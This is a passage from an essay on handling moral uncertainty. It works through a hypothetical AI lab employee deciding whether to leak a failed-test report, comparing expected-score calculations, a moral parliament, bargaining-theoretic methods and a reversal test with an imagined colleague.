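A small credence in duty-based ethics doesn't change the answer. If Leila gave 0.9 to the outcome view and 0.05 to each of the two duty-based views, the leak would score 1.3 and the warning 0.75, so she should still leak, as she would under the outcome view alone. If she divides her duty-based credence equally between the two views, the warning scores higher than the leak only when that credence exceeds about 0.22 in total.

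She could avoid the arithmetic by following the view she finds most likely, in which case she would leak with either set of credences. But this method depends on how she counts views. Suppose she notices that her outcome view is really four slightly different theories, each with a credence of 0.15. With the first set, promise-keeping and non-complicity are then tied as the most likely views at 0.2, and they support opposite actions. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* makes the same objection using the example of someone choosing between meat and salad, whose choice changes when she divides consequentialism into two versions.

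### How far to trust the numbers

The scores are more arbitrary than the credences. Newberry and Ord point out that no way of comparing scores across moral theories is widely accepted. In Leila's table, the scores for the two duty-based views span ten points, while those for the outcome view span only two. The three views don't require these ranges. If she tripled the outcome scores, the leak would score higher with the first set of credences too, by 1.6 to 1.2.

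One proposed solution is to treat the views equally by setting each one's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. The warning then scores 0.9 on promise-keeping, 0.8 on non-complicity and 0.5 on the outcome view. With the first set of credences, its expected score is 0.64, compared with 0.8 for the leak. The warning's top score in the table therefore depended on the assumption that Leila's duties were worth much more than the results. That assumption may be reasonable, but she needs to defend it, because the calculation doesn't justify it.

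Some duties may not allow trade-offs at all. Scoring a leak at −10 implies that enough good elsewhere could make up for it, which someone who thinks promises are absolute would deny. Leila could use a much larger negative number, but then a view she thinks unlikely may determine the result. With the second set of credences, the warning wins if she scores the leak below −27 on the promise-keeping view, even though she gives that view only a 5 percent chance of being right. The Happier Lives Institute describes this problem as one small part of you being able to "bully" the rest. If she also treats taking part in a deception as absolutely forbidden, both silence and the leak become infinitely bad, and the warning wins by default whatever her credences are.

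A person can also favor whichever duty suits what she already wants to do. Leila may find arguments about complicity more persuasive if she is angry about a promotion she didn't get, or arguments for keeping promises more persuasive if her shares are about to vest. Moving only 0.08 of her credence from promise-keeping to non-complicity would change the recommended action from a warning to a leak, and few people know their own moral credences that precisely. It would help to write the credences down before working out what they imply, but that is hard for someone who has already read the table.

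Facts can change the result as much as moral theories do. The +2 for the leak is Leila's guess about its effects. Because of the unilateralist's curse, she should lower that guess if other people who have seen the report think a leak would do more harm than good. If she cut it to +0.5, the warning would rank first even with the second set of credences. Talking to a colleague who knows how attackers might use the report could therefore help her more than reading more about ethics.

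### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord prefer to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and you do what they decide. A view gets no extra delegates for implying higher stakes, which largely prevents views with extreme stakes from overriding the others. Bostrom (2009) had already sketched the idea, calling it a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

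With the first set of credences, Leila's parliament has 20 delegates for promise-keeping, 20 for non-complicity and 60 for the outcome view. A plain vote would produce a leak, because 80 of the 100 delegates rank it above the public warning, the compromise one might expect.

Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives majorities a reason to bargain with minorities. If Leila's delegates made no deal, they would expect a 20 percent chance of silence and an 80 percent chance of a leak. The average scores would be −8 for promise-keeping, −2 for non-complicity and +1.6 for the outcome view. If they all agreed on the warning, the scores would be −1, −2 and +1. The promise-keeping delegates would gain 7 points and the non-complicity delegates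 would gain nothing. The outcome delegates would lose 0.6 points, so as things stand they would refuse.

They might agree if they got something in return, such as the promise-keeping delegates' support in some other decision. The delegates may also propose new options. Suppose one suggests that Leila report the failed test in confidence to an official who can make the lab correct its announcement, and that this scores −2 on promise-keeping, −1 on non-complicity and +1.8 on the outcome view. Every delegate prefers that to the gamble, so all 100 could vote for it. It also has the highest expected score, 0.48, so Leila would have chosen it by adding up scores if she had thought of it. The parliament's advantage is that it gives her a reason to keep looking for an option that all the views can accept. The delegates won't always agree on one, though. With the second set of credences, promise-keeping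 has only five delegates, and the others would do better to refuse the deal and leak.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imaginary debate with a formula from the theory of bargaining. For each view, you take the amount by which an option improves on some fallback, and raise it to the power of your credence in the view. You then multiply the results and choose the option with the highest product. If the fallback is the worst score on each view, the public warning improves on it by 9, 8 and 1, so with the first set of credences its product is

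9^0.2 × 8^0.2 × 1^0.6 ≈ 2.4.

Silence and the leak each give at least one view no improvement, so their products are zero. The warning also has the highest product under the second set of credences, at about 2.3.

The method favors compromise here because it in effect gives every view a veto. The leak would still score zero if Leila's credence in promise-keeping were one in a million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow people to choose by lottery, which changes the answer. With the first set of credences, Leila's best bargain would be to leak with a probability of about 54 percent and otherwise give the public warning. With the second set, the probability of a leak rises to about 87 percent. Hardly anyone who wants a compromise would be satisfied with a lottery, a point Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make about a donor torn between two charities. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is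 worse overall than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge faults in the parliament as well. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and its decisions can depend on whether you consider choices one at a time or together. With so much disagreement about method, Leila shouldn't leak a report just because one of these methods narrowly favours it. But none of them would lead her to stay silent with either set of credences, which is a better reason to rule silence out than any single calculation would be.

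### A colleague with the opposite cause

Leila can check her reasoning by asking whether she would accept it from a colleague who wanted to leak for the opposite cause. Suppose Victor works on a model that helps doctors find cancers early. The lab has delayed its release and told the public that the reasons are technical, citing an accuracy study that Victor wrote. He knows that the model works and that the executives actually delayed it out of fear of bad publicity. He thinks that people are dying because of the delay, and he wants to give a newspaper the internal memo that shows the real reason.

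Victor can fill in the same table, since he has promised confidentiality, the lab is using his work to mislead people, and he expects a leak to do some good. If he adopts Leila's second set of credences, the leak scores highest for him by the same margin. Leila may feel that he ought to keep the memo to himself and only say in public that he thinks the delay is a mistake. If she feels this and accepts the scores, her credence in promise-keeping is probably above 0.13, the point at which the leak stops scoring highest. She should then use that higher credence in her own case and give the public warning.

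She doesn't have to treat the two causes as equally good. She may have a failed test while Victor has only a rough estimate of how many patients the delay will harm, or his memo may name people who did nothing wrong. These are fair reasons to judge the leaks differently, because Victor could use them against her if their positions were reversed. She can't fairly rely on her belief that her cause is the right one, because Victor believes the same about his.

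Passing the test doesn't prove that a leak is justified, because two reckless employees could accept each other's arguments. An invented colleague is also easy to satisfy, so Leila would learn more by sharing her reasoning, but not the confidential details, with a real person who disagrees with her about AI.

The test can count against silence too. If Leila thinks Jeffrey Wigand was right to tell a court what his employer knew about cigarettes, she can't also hold that a confidentiality agreement alone settles her own case.
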